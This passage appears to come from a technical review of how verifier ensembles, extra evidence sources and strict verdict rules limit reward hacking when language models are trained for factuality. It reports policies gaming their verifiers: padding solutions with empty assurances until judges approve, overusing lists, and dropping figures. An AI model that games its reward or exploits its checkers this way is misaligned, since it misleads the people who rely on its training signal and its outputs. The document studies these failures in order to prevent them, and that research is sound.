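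J_eff summarises averages, so it can hide the pattern of errors that matters for voting. If three verifiers each accept 10% of false claims, and exactly two of them share every mistake, the correlation is 0.44. Requiring unanimity then accepts no false claims, but majority voting accepts 15%, more than a single verifier does. If the same correlation came from claims that get past all three, as in the table, unanimity would accept 4.7% and a majority 5.6%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that, for real judges, the better voting method also depended on whether errors were shared by most of the judges or concentrated in a smaller group. The paper recommends using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data.

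### How often language-model judges err together

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that its nine judges carried about two effective votes. The judges were language models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. In a task resembling claim verification, they decided whether one short text entailed a second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

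Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28% to 36% of 1,000 pairs from the main dataset. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective number of independent judges of 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation with independent errors, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

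When all nine judges chose the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time. Equally accurate judges with independent errors would almost never agree on a wrong answer, so agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Adding judges beyond the first five helped little, because those five supplied 90% of the effective votes. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error rates statistically, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct labels.

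It is uncertain how far these figures carry over to factuality training. About half of the mistakes on the 51 pairs were contradiction labels where people found no contradiction. This mistake may lead a claim verifier to reject a true claim, but not to accept a false one. Kohli does not report the correlation for false supports alone, which could be lower or higher than 0.39. Some of the apparent errors may also reflect pairs that people found ambiguous, but differences in difficulty, measured by annotator disagreement, explained only 7% of the gap in Kohli's main analysis and 13.5% in a finer one.

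Choosing more accurate verifiers does not seem to make their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among their ten main judges, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They found stronger dependence among accurate frontier models, including models from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern for multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if both were accurate overall, or if they shared a developer or base architecture.

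Using different types of judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that their errors were correlated. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high reasoning effort. The paper suggests several possible causes, including overly literal reading, common training data and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot distinguish between them.

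All of these studies measured fixed outputs, so they do not show whether a policy in training would learn to trigger the shared errors.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Developers might hope to detect exploitation by watching for disagreement among the verifiers. Afrin and Shihab show why this works only for errors that the verifiers do not share. In their simplest model, each verifier's score is the true quality of the response plus an error, and the error has two independent parts: c, which is the same for every verifier, and u, which differs between them. The variance of the ensemble's mean error is

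Var(c) + Var(u)/n,

while the expected disagreement is

((n − 1)/n) × Var(u).

The shared part c does not appear in the second expression, so how often verifiers disagree does not show how reliable their average is, and they can all be wrong even when they rarely disagree.

No analysis of the scores alone can separate response quality from an error that all the verifiers share. If a quantity h varies from one response to another and averages zero, adding h to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every verifier's error leaves all the scores unchanged. A high score from every verifier is therefore equally consistent with a good response judged accurately and a poor response that all of them overrate. Moya and colleagues proved a similar limit for training records from a single verifier, and the argument here shows that adding verifiers does not remove it. Distinguishing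 the two cases requires outside evidence of quality, such as human labels, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

Random errors in the reference check can also mislead, because they look exactly like an error that all the verifiers share. A wrong reference label makes every verifier that judged correctly appear wrong at once, without changing how much the verifiers disagree with each other. This is another reason for caution about the correlations measured above, which treat human labels as correct.

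Afrin and Shihab propose a correction that uses two anchors with independent errors and keeps only the part of the apparent error that shows up against both. In a simulation, it recovered a true variance of 0.625 to within 0.002. Real anchors worked less well. Two held-out judges from different model families had a moderate rank correlation of 0.42 on answers to school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

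They also derive a bound for systems that draw K answers and keep the one the ensemble scores highest. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected loss in quality relative to the best of the K answers is at most 2√(2v log K), where v is σ²/J_eff. Compared with one verifier, nine independent verifiers would cut this bound by two thirds, while nine with an effective number of 2.18 would cut it by one third. The guarantee does not extend to a policy that keeps training against the verifiers, because training can change the error distribution the bound depends on.

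A small test on the same kind of selection found a modest benefit from averaging judges' scores. Five judges scored up to 32 answers to each of 120 test problems in school mathematics. Averaging their scores raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over single judges, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The worst-case rule, the disagreement penalty and weights based on the measured correlations were not reliably better than the plain average. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the test had little power to detect differences between the rules.

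### Ensembles in preference training

The first systematic training evidence came from Coste and colleagues in 2023. They studied reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to give higher scores to the answers people would prefer. Training against a reward model often leads to overoptimisation, where the reward keeps rising but quality measured by a reference check falls. To measure this cheaply, they used a preference model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, on its choices for 46,000 prompts. The policy trained against these reward models had 1.4 billion parameters.

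Each ensemble contained five reward models trained from the same starting model on the same data, differing only in their random seeds. In one condition, Coste and colleagues also flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

With best-of-n sampling, which generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, ensembles raised the final reference score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. Under noise, taking the plain mean still led to overoptimisation, while the worst-case rule and the variance penalty did not.

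Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Over 3,000 steps of PPO without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which limited its performance considerably.

The variance penalty seems to have worked by keeping the policy away from answers that some of the five reward models overrated. With noisy labels and the plain mean, the policy moved towards such answers during training, so the variance among the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold. With the penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

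This is good evidence that ensembles reduce errors peculiar to one model, but weaker evidence that they reduce shared errors. The flipped labels followed no pattern, so they did not lead all five models to prefer the same false signal. The reward models also learned from another model's preferences, which may be easier to imitate than people's.

### A factual-consistency reward, and failures that survived

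Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and a wider range of ensembles. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and then fine-tuned each model five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

One of their three tasks is closer to claim verification than any other ensemble experiment described here. A policy wrote summaries of news articles, and the reward came from models trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Each summary thus served as a claim and its article as the evidence. Before training, the reward models were 87% to 91% accurate on held-out examples, depending on size.

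Ensembles helped only slightly on this task, and varying the pretraining made little difference. Under every reward model, and under the ensemble of all five, the summaries quickly became shorter and lost their numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the models rewarded the same simple strategy, so the ensemble could correct little.

But a short summary without figures may be consistent with the article. In that case the verdicts were right, and the problem was that the reward gave no credit for detail. The evaluation does not show how much of the change involved wrong verdicts, because the reference score came from a larger model trained on the same data and no people checked the summaries. The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about relying on ensembles in factuality training, but it does not cleanly measure how well they prevent verifier exploitation.

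The other tasks show a clearer benefit. One was summarizing Reddit posts, with a reward learned from human preferences. The table gives the average score from a larger reference reward model after PPO. The ensembles averaged their members' rewards.

| Size of reward models | KL coefficient | One model | Five, same pretraining | Five, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
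| 220 million | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 770 million | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 3 billion | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

At the smallest size, the weaker KL penalty lowered the score in every setup, but less for ensembles whose members had different pretraining. At the largest size, the two kinds of ensemble scored about the same on this measure. In best-of-64 selection with 3-billion-parameter models, however, the answers selected by ensembles with different pretraining beat the starting model's answers 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model.

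Some undesirable behaviors persisted with every ensemble. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. On the helpful-assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data contained lists, but about half of the policy's answers did after training against the ensemble. The reward models had all learned to associate lists with quality, so none penalized the policy for overusing them.

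The reference check, a larger reward model trained on the preference data, also missed some of the overoptimisation. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen that data, detected more. A reference check can therefore miss errors even when it is kept out of the reward, if it has learned the same errors as the models used in the reward.

Coste and colleagues were more optimistic about ensembles than Eisenstein and colleagues, but their results are compatible. Ensembles helped in both studies, and the failures that remained in Eisenstein and colleagues' study involved features that every reward model favoured, a situation that the earlier study was not set up to create. The two groups disagree more about how to combine the reward models' scores. Coste and colleagues found a clear advantage for the worst-case rule and the variance penalty under label noise, whereas Eisenstein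 and colleagues found small differences between rules, with the mean usually best or close to it.

### Training against several language-model judges

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had already tried judge aggregation on school mathematics when Gupta and Joshi listed it as untested in reinforcement learning. A judge read the policy's solution without seeing the correct answer, and the reward was the log-probability that the judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With the policy judging itself, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions had filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

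Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed late in training as before, because the policy learned to use wording that most of the judges scored highly.

This failure is more informative because the reward averaged the judges' log-probabilities, which is stricter than averaging their probabilities. If three judges give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the mean probability is about 0.75, but the mean log-probability corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. One firm objection should therefore have reduced the reward sharply, so the successful wording probably avoided firm objections. However, the judges were small models that had not been trained as verifiers and had no evidence to consult, and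 one of them was changing along with the policy.

Giving the judge the correct answer was more effective. When the policy judged itself but was given the answer for 10% of training prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Such answers are easy to obtain in mathematics, but factuality training would need trusted labels for claims, from people or another independent source.

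A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison of one claim verifier with several in factuality training, so the size of the benefit there is unknown. Ensembles probably help against weaknesses specific to one verifier, such as a keyword that leads only one model to accept a claim. They are unlikely to help when all the verifiers read the same misleading page, where different evidence would be more useful than different models.

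### Costs and cheaper variants

An ensemble of n equal verifiers needs n times the computation of one. In Chen and colleagues' system, five complete copies of the verifier would raise the total from 72 processors to 200. Verifiers can share the steps that extract claims and search for evidence, but then they also share any mistakes made in those steps.

Running the verifiers one at a time saves computation without changing the final verdict. If acceptance must be unanimous, the process can stop at the first rejection. When half of all claims are true and three verifiers have independent error rates of 10%, this takes an average of 1.9 verdicts per claim instead of 3. A majority vote needs the third verifier only when the first two disagree, so it takes an average of 2.2 verdicts. However, the hardest claims take longer to check than they would if the verifiers ran in parallel.

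A similar arrangement can recover true claims that a strict verifier rejects. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that is used in mathematical training only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. It improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. Accepting a claim when any verifier accepts it would suit a verifier like VeriScore, which seems to err mainly by rejecting true claims. But it also rewards the policy for false claims that only the weakest verifier accepts. Three independent verifiers that each accept 10% of false claims would together accept 27% of them. TinyV's own false-support rate is unreported.

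Other methods combine models before training begins. Weight averaging merges the parameters of several reward models into one, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single model. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, instead copied parts of one model eight times, trained the copies together on preference data and merged them. In PPO training with a 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, their better versions generally earned higher reference scores than either weight averaging or ensembles of four separate models. Scores still fell after peaking, so some overoptimisation remained. The comparison also involved weak reward models. On one helpfulness test, the single-model baseline picked the preferred answer only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing.

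Merged models and ensembles with a shared backbone save money by starting from the same pretrained model. Sharing that model is also their main weakness, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate the same answers. Among their 3-billion-parameter models, two with the same pretraining chose the same best summary out of 16 about 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two with different pretraining.

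The same budget could instead pay for one better verifier. A better verifier reduced exploitation in the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, but it was substantially more expensive to run than the weaker one. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles added to the gains from larger reward models, so developers can combine the two approaches. Neither group compared them at equal cost. For claim verification, that comparison would need to include how often a candidate verifier accepts the same false claims as the existing one, measured on labelled samples of the policy's output. A second verifier that repeats most of those mistakes would add little protection for its full cost.

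## Several bodies of evidence

Adding verifiers does little good when they all read the same misleading page. Suppose the top search result gives the wrong founding year for a small company. Five models that read it will probably all accept that year, whereas a single model that also reads the company's entry in a business register can detect the conflict. Extra models help when a verifier misreads the evidence, but extra sources are needed to catch errors in the evidence itself. Extra sources can also let a verifier confirm true claims that its original evidence corpus did not cover. How well they protect against false support depends on their independence, meaning that a mistake in one source does not make the same mistake in another more likely.

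### Rules for combining sources

A source can support a claim, contradict it or contain nothing relevant. The most lenient rule accepts a claim if any source supports it. A stricter rule requires support from two independent sources. A veto rule accepts a claim if at least one source supports it and none contradicts it. Developers can also rank sources by reliability and use the highest-ranked one that addresses the claim.

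The table gives invented figures for how often an encyclopedia and a web search each support or contradict obscure true claims, such as the year a village school opened, and widely repeated false ones, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. In the remaining cases, the source contains nothing relevant.

| Source | Obscure true claims | Widely repeated false claims |
|---|---|---|
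| Encyclopedia | supports 20%, contradicts 2% | supports 10%, contradicts 60% |
| Web search | supports 60%, contradicts 10% | supports 60%, contradicts 30% |

If the two sources are independent, the rules accept the following shares of claims. J is the signal strength for a policy that writes only these two types of claim.

| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
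| Encyclopedia alone | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Web search alone | 60% | 60% | 0.00 |
| Either source supports | 68% | 64% | 0.04 |
| Both sources support | 12% | 6% | 0.06 |
| One supports, neither contradicts | 65% | 25% | 0.40 |
| Encyclopedia first, then web search | 67% | 28% | 0.39 |

Accepting support from either source confirms more true claims than any other rule, but it also accepts more false ones. Requiring support from both reduces false support to 6% but rejects 88% of the obscure true claims, so a policy trained this way could learn to leave out anything that only one source covers. The veto and the ranking do much better here because the encyclopedia contradicts most of the popular falsehoods. If the encyclopedia contained nothing relevant to those falsehoods, the veto would accept 61% of the false claims and the ranking 64%.

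A veto can also block true claims, for example when an outdated page contradicts a claim about a recent change. And it works only if the search finds the contradiction, which it may not, because searching for a false claim's own wording tends to return pages that repeat it. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) therefore searched for both each claim and a negated version written by a language model. With Google as the source, the extra search raised the average accuracy of five verifiers from 40.4% to 43.0% on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims collected from fact-checking organisations.

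### Whether the sources are independent

Web pages copy from one another and from Wikipedia, and a Google search often returns the Wikipedia article itself, so the number of websites or corpora that support a claim can overstate the amount of independent evidence. If one website copies its falsehoods from another, requiring support from both gives no more protection against those falsehoods than requiring support from one. The same is true of requiring agreement between verifiers that share errors.

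Removing duplicate text solves only part of this problem. Biswas and Uzuner filter out overlapping sentences, but a reworded copy would pass the filter, and they do not test how often their sources share an origin. Developers could measure how dependent two sources are by taking a labelled sample of false claims and comparing how often both sources support a claim with how often they would if their errors were independent. Researchers have used a similar method for language-model judges.

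### Accuracy with more than one corpus

Biswas and Uzuner compared Wikipedia, PubMed (a database of biomedical abstracts) and Google, separately and together. In the combined condition, the verifier received the sentences from each source that were most similar to the claim and weighed them without a fixed rule. The table gives the average accuracy of five open models. For each model, the "best single source" is the one that gave it the highest score, and developers would not know in advance which source that was.

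| Dataset | Wikipedia | Best single source | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 42.3% | 59.0% | 60.3% |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 31.4% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| PubHealth (health claims) | 30.7% | 50.1% | 50.3% |
| LIAR (political statements) | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |

Combining the sources was better than using Wikipedia alone on every dataset, but it beat the best single source in only 10 of 20 model-dataset pairs. The single-source figures for SciFact come from searches on the original claim only. When the searches also include the negated claim, the best source averages 60.5% on SciFact and the count falls to 8 of 20. On LIAR, adding Wikipedia and PubMed to Google lowered accuracy for all five models, probably because the added sentences had little to do with politics.

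Stammbach, Zhang and Ash (2021) had found much the same with older models in *The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking*. They ran one checking system on six sets of claims, with evidence from Wikipedia, scientific abstracts, the New York Times and Google. Pooling all four sources usually worked about as well as using the one closest to the subject of the claims, and sometimes worse. The choice of source could change the verdict. For instance, the system left the true claim that water vapour is the main greenhouse gas unresolved when it used Wikipedia, but found it supported when it used scientific abstracts. Vladika and Matthes (2024), in *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, likewise found PubMed better for specialised biomedical claims and Wikipedia better for everyday health questions.

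Choosing the right source may therefore matter more than adding sources. In the study by Stammbach and colleagues, the best overall method chose one source for each set of claims, based on the system's confidence that the retrieved sentences were relevant evidence. This method needs no labelled claims, so developers could apply it to each subject in a training set.

Neither study reports false supports separately from other errors, so their accuracy figures do not show whether a second corpus removes the errors that a policy could exploit. A limited search found no training run that compares one corpus with several. The closest is *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), which trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer factual questions with and without a reward computed from a text corpus. Removing that reward lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 59.6% on TriviaQA and from 45.5% to 39.8% on NQ-Open, two sets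 of short questions. This result supports using a corpus but does not test whether adding a second one helps, so the case for several corpora in factuality training rests on claim-checking accuracy measured outside training.

### Evidence used in training

Live Google search, which Chen and colleagues used, covers recent and obscure subjects, but its results can change during a run and include unreliable pages. A fixed copy of Wikipedia gives the same results every time but covers fewer subjects. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a fixed cache of pages for each prompt, which avoids new searches but leaves the verifier without evidence for claims the pages do not cover.

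Verifiers can also learn how to search. In *Veri-R1*, He, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to query a single trusted corpus up to three times per claim. The verifier received the full reward for a "support" or "refute" verdict only if it identified all the evidence annotators had listed, which discouraged verdicts based on only part of a claim.

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed retrieval from the training loop. Their method, KLCF, rewards the policy for stating facts that the untrained model already expresses and that a verifier has confirmed.

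### How KLCF replaces retrieval

Before training, the model answers each question eight times. Another model splits the answers into claims, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger open model, checks each claim against ten documents from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, form a checklist of about 11 facts per question. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a truthfulness model, which scores new claims without looking anything up.

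During training, a checklist verifier marks each fact on the list as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Suppose an answer agrees with 6 of 11 facts, contradicts 1 and omits 4. Its checklist recall is 6/11, or 0.55, and its checklist precision is 6/7, or 0.86. If the truthfulness model gives the answer's claims an average score of 0.80, the factual part of the reward is

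0.25 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.75.

Other terms cover general quality, length and format. Irrelevant true statements do not improve the checklist scores, so the model has less incentive to pad its answers, but safe claims can still raise the average truthfulness score.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B, trained directly from the base model. FActScore is the share of claims in biographies that Wikipedia supports. Li and colleagues also used it as a competing reward. LongWiki is a benchmark of long answers on Wikipedia topics, and its recall measures how close an answer comes to 32 supported claims. The win rate is again against the untrained model, here on Factory-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

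| Reward | FActScore (%) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.8 | 43.5 | 66.1 | – |
| FActScore | 54.8 | 47.3 | 53.2 | 35.9 |
| KLCF, checklist only | 48.8 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 81.5 |
| KLCF, truthfulness only | 69.6 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 15.3 |
| KLCF, both | 61.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 65.5 |

Using the truthfulness model alone produced the most precise answers, but they contained much less information and usually lost to the untrained model's answers. Using the checklist alone kept the answers informative but did not make them much more accurate. Using both improved on the untrained model in every column.

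KLCF's advantage over the FActScore reward is mainly in coverage. When Li and colleagues started from a fine-tuned model, the FActScore reward gave higher precision on LongWiki than KLCF (64.7% versus 59.7%) but much lower recall (47.2% versus 66.3%). Adding a term for the number of claims to the FActScore reward raised its recall to 61.6%, so much of the difference in recall comes from the design of the reward rather than how KLCF obtains its evidence.

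Even without retrieval during training, KLCF's reward depends on one corpus and one verifier. If Wikipedia is wrong, or Qwen2.5-72B misreads it, a false claim can enter the checklist, and the policy is rewarded for repeating it throughout training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the base model's knowledge could reinforce its mistakes, and they expect the Wikipedia check to correct some of them. The method is also designed to discourage new knowledge, so a true claim that the base model would rarely make may receive a low score.

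The truthfulness model adds errors. On a test set with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, the 14-billion-parameter version classified 83.5% of claims correctly. Its training data left out the 17% of claims that Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted, even though invented details are likely to fall into this group. It also judges each claim from its text alone, without a document that could contradict a persuasive falsehood, which may make it easier to exploit through wording.

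The published scores cannot show how much exploitation occurred. The FActScore and Factory-Hard evaluations used the same Wikipedia copy and the same 72-billion-parameter judge that labelled the training data, so a false claim accepted through a shared error would count as correct in both training and evaluation. The average truthfulness score rose from 0.85 to 0.95 during training, but this score is the reward itself, not a reference check. The win rates come from a different model, but the checklist-only version had the highest win rate in the table with almost no gain in accuracy.

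### The same evidence for several claims

Most claim verifiers search separately for each claim, even when several claims concern the same person or event. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that such verifiers made 36 to 104 searches per answer, and that 23.5% to 66.5% of the links they retrieved were repeats. The overlap persisted when the search queries differed, so saving the results of identical queries would not remove it. Because of this overlap, one misleading page can affect several verdicts in an answer, so errors in those verdicts are less independent than the number of searches suggests.

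EAVer is a verifier that Zheng and colleagues trained to manage its own searches. It groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about the whole group, it gives its verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, summarises the results in a short note and uses the note for every claim in the group. On the same answers, EAVer made 3.4 searches per answer, and 0.3% of the links were repeats.

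Reusing evidence did not increase false support in tests by Zheng and colleagues. On FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labelled claims, EAVer accepted 35.9% of unsupported claims with the notes and 40.3% without them. VeriScore accepted 50.3% of the same claims, far above the 4% false-support rate that Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore suggested. The two VeriScore figures are not directly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues ran it with GPT-4.1 and on different answers, and some of the unsupported claims may be true. Still, a low false-support rate on one set of answers is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

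The confidence rule is risky if EAVer supplies the reward. EAVer was right on 85.1% of the claims it judged with high confidence, but it judged many of them from memory. A policy could learn to write false claims that sound familiar enough for EAVer to judge without searching. Zheng and colleagues tested EAVer only as a checker, so it is unknown whether this would happen.

### Filtering the web by date and site

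Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenFC*, trained a verifier to search the web and read pages. Its tools removed pages published after the claim and pages without a clear date. They also blocked fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, along with the fact-checking sections of news sites. Many of the training claims came from professional fact-checkers, so an unrestricted search could have returned a published verdict. The verifier would then have learned to look up verdicts instead of assessing the evidence.

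In factuality training, by contrast, the policy's claims usually have no published verdict to leak, and a fact-checking article may be the best evidence against a widely repeated falsehood. Blocking these articles would weaken a veto rule on such falsehoods, where it is most useful. A date limit can also remove the page that corrects an outdated source.

The results for OpenFC suggest another difficulty with vetoes. A verifier that often misses conflicting evidence cannot apply a veto reliably, even when it has retrieved the contradicting page. OpenFC has a separate verdict for conflicting evidence, and its F1 score for that verdict was 75.9% on a set of numerical claims but only 26.4% on AVeriTeC and 16.2% on a set of climate claims.

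Wang and colleagues also point out that a "no information" label in SciFact refers only to that dataset's collection of abstracts. Evidence may exist elsewhere, so a reward that treats missing evidence as refutation can wrongly count a true claim as refuted whenever the collection lacks the relevant evidence.

### Searches, latency and tokens

Li and colleagues measured the resources needed to score 50 answers with three rewards, using models of the same size on two Nvidia H100 processors and running up to 100 requests at once. The table gives averages per answer.

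| Reward | Searches | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 52 | 56,700 | 5,900 | 10.6 |
| VeriScore | 33 | 334,100 | 3,400 | 10.9 |
| KLCF | 0 | 1,450 | 850 | 2.0 |

In training, KLCF took 127 seconds per step to calculate rewards, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. Generating the answers and updating the policy took the same time with both, so the whole step took 212 seconds instead of 1,141. Preparing the checklists and models took about 20 hours, so KLCF starts to save time after about 78 steps. Developers can reuse the checklists and models in later runs.

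Chen and colleagues' training run used 16,000 scores. At the rates in the table, VeriScore would make about 520,000 searches to produce that many. EAVer, which averaged 3.1 searches per answer across its two main benchmarks, would make about 50,000. OpenFC averaged 9.1 searches and page visits per claim, so it would make about 2.9 million if each answer had 20 claims. These totals are rough because the studies used different answers and counted different operations.

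Searching a second corpus for every claim would double the number of searches and lengthen the verifier's input. Ranking the sources can reduce both, because the verifier needs the second source only when the first contains nothing relevant. In the invented example, with equal numbers of the two types of claim, ranking takes 1.54 searches per claim instead of 2. With a veto, the verifier still has to search the second source for a contradiction when the first supports a claim.

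## Conservative verdicts

Unlike extra verifiers or extra sources, a conservative verdict rule adds almost no computation, because it only changes how the existing verifier's output becomes a reward. It withholds the reward in doubtful cases, which reduces the number of false claims rewarded but also the number of true ones. Whether this helps depends on how many true claims the rule rejects and on which kind of error does more damage in training.

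### Higher thresholds and missing evidence

Many verifiers score each claim and accept it if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold lowers the false-support rate and raises the false-refute rate. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with mean 1 for true claims and mean −1 for false claims, and a standard deviation of 1 for both.

| Threshold | False support | False refute | J |
|---|---|---|---|
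| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 0.48 |

The signal strength J is highest at a threshold of 0, where a score is equally likely to come from a true claim or a false one. If errors are random, a stricter threshold therefore weakens the training signal. But it also makes weak exploits less effective. A phrase that adds 1 to a false claim's score gets 50% of false claims past a threshold of 0, but only 16% past a threshold of 1. If a phrase makes the verifier certain that a false claim is true, the claim passes at any threshold.

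*Only Say What You Know* derives the best threshold on a statement's probability of being true for including it in an answer. If including a true statement does u₁ of good and including a false one does u₂ of harm, the threshold is u₂/(u₁ + u₂). For example, if a falsehood does three times as much harm as a truth does good, the threshold is 0.75. If the estimated probability is never off by more than ε, the expected loss from relying on it is at most (u₁ + u₂)ε per statement. Training a policy weakens this guarantee, because the reward favours statements whose estimated probability is too high.

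The reward also needs a rule for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. A strict rule gives credit only to claims the evidence supports, as VeriScore does. A lenient rule gives credit to every claim the evidence doesn't contradict. In the invented example from the discussion of multiple sources, the encyclopedia alone gave a J of 0.10 under the strict rule. The encyclopedia contradicted only 2% of the obscure true claims but 60% of the popular falsehoods, so the lenient rule accepts 98% of the true claims and 40% of the false ones, which gives a J of 0.58.

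The strict rule does better on invented details that no source mentions. If the encyclopedia supports 1% of these details and contradicts 2%, the strict rule accepts 1% of them, while the lenient rule accepts 98%, the same share as for obscure true claims. J is then zero for the lenient rule, and the reward does not train the policy to stop inventing details.

### Paying only when every claim passes

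The strictest rule rewards a response only if all of it passes. When a verifier judges claims one by one, the arithmetic is the same as for requiring unanimity among verifiers, with claims in place of verifiers.

Suppose the verifier has 3% false refutes and 15% false supports, so J is 0.82 per claim, and that its errors are independent. A fully correct response with 20 claims passes with probability 0.97²⁰, or 54%. If one of the 20 claims is false, the response passes with probability 0.97¹⁹ × 0.15, or 8%. J for distinguishing these two types of response is the difference, only about 0.46.

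This drop in J overstates the loss. If the reward were the share of accepted claims, the same two responses would differ by 0.041 on average, but that reward also varies much less by chance. Measured in standard deviations of the difference between the two responses' rewards, the gap is 0.81 under the all-or-nothing rule and 0.73 under the share of claims, so the two rules are about equally good at detecting a single error.

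The all-or-nothing rule does much worse on responses with several errors. A response with five false claims and one with ten both pass less than 0.01% of the time, so a policy that improves from ten errors to five gets almost no extra reward. If the reward were instead the share of claims the verifier accepts, its expected value would rise from 0.56 to 0.77. When every response in a group fails, all the rewards are the same, and GRPO gets no learning signal from them.

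False refutes make this worse. The audit by Amatya and colleagues suggested that VeriScore rejects about 27% of true claims. At that rate, if errors were independent, a fully correct response with 20 claims would pass about once in 540 attempts. The actual pass rate would be higher because false refutes tend to cluster when one page is missing, but an all-or-nothing rule based on these verdicts would still provide very little training signal.

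If the rule tolerates one rejected claim, fully correct responses in the example with 3% false refutes pass 88% of the time, and responses with three false claims pass 4% of the time. However, responses with one false claim now pass 61% of the time, so the reward does little to train the policy to remove its last false claim.

### The pressure to write less

The next table uses the same error rates but varies the response length. The last column shows how often a response passes if each claim has a 90% chance of being true.

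| Claims | Fully correct response passes | One false claim passes | J | 90% accurate policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 13% | 0.73 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% | 11% | 0.62 | 30% |
| 20 | 54% | 8% | 0.46 | 9% |
| 40 | 30% | 5% | 0.25 | 1% |

Cutting a response from 20 claims to 10 more than triples its chance of passing, without making the policy more accurate. An extra claim can only reduce the chance of passing, even if it is true, whereas a true claim could raise a reward based on the share of supported claims. An answer of "I don't know" always passes, so something other than the factuality reward has to keep the answers informative.

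This pressure would remain even with a perfect verifier. The 90% accurate policy would pass 35% of the time with 10 claims and 12% of the time with 20.

### A binary reward based on contradictions

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used an all-or-nothing reward for factuality training, without checking claims separately. This binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the response and a set of retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise.

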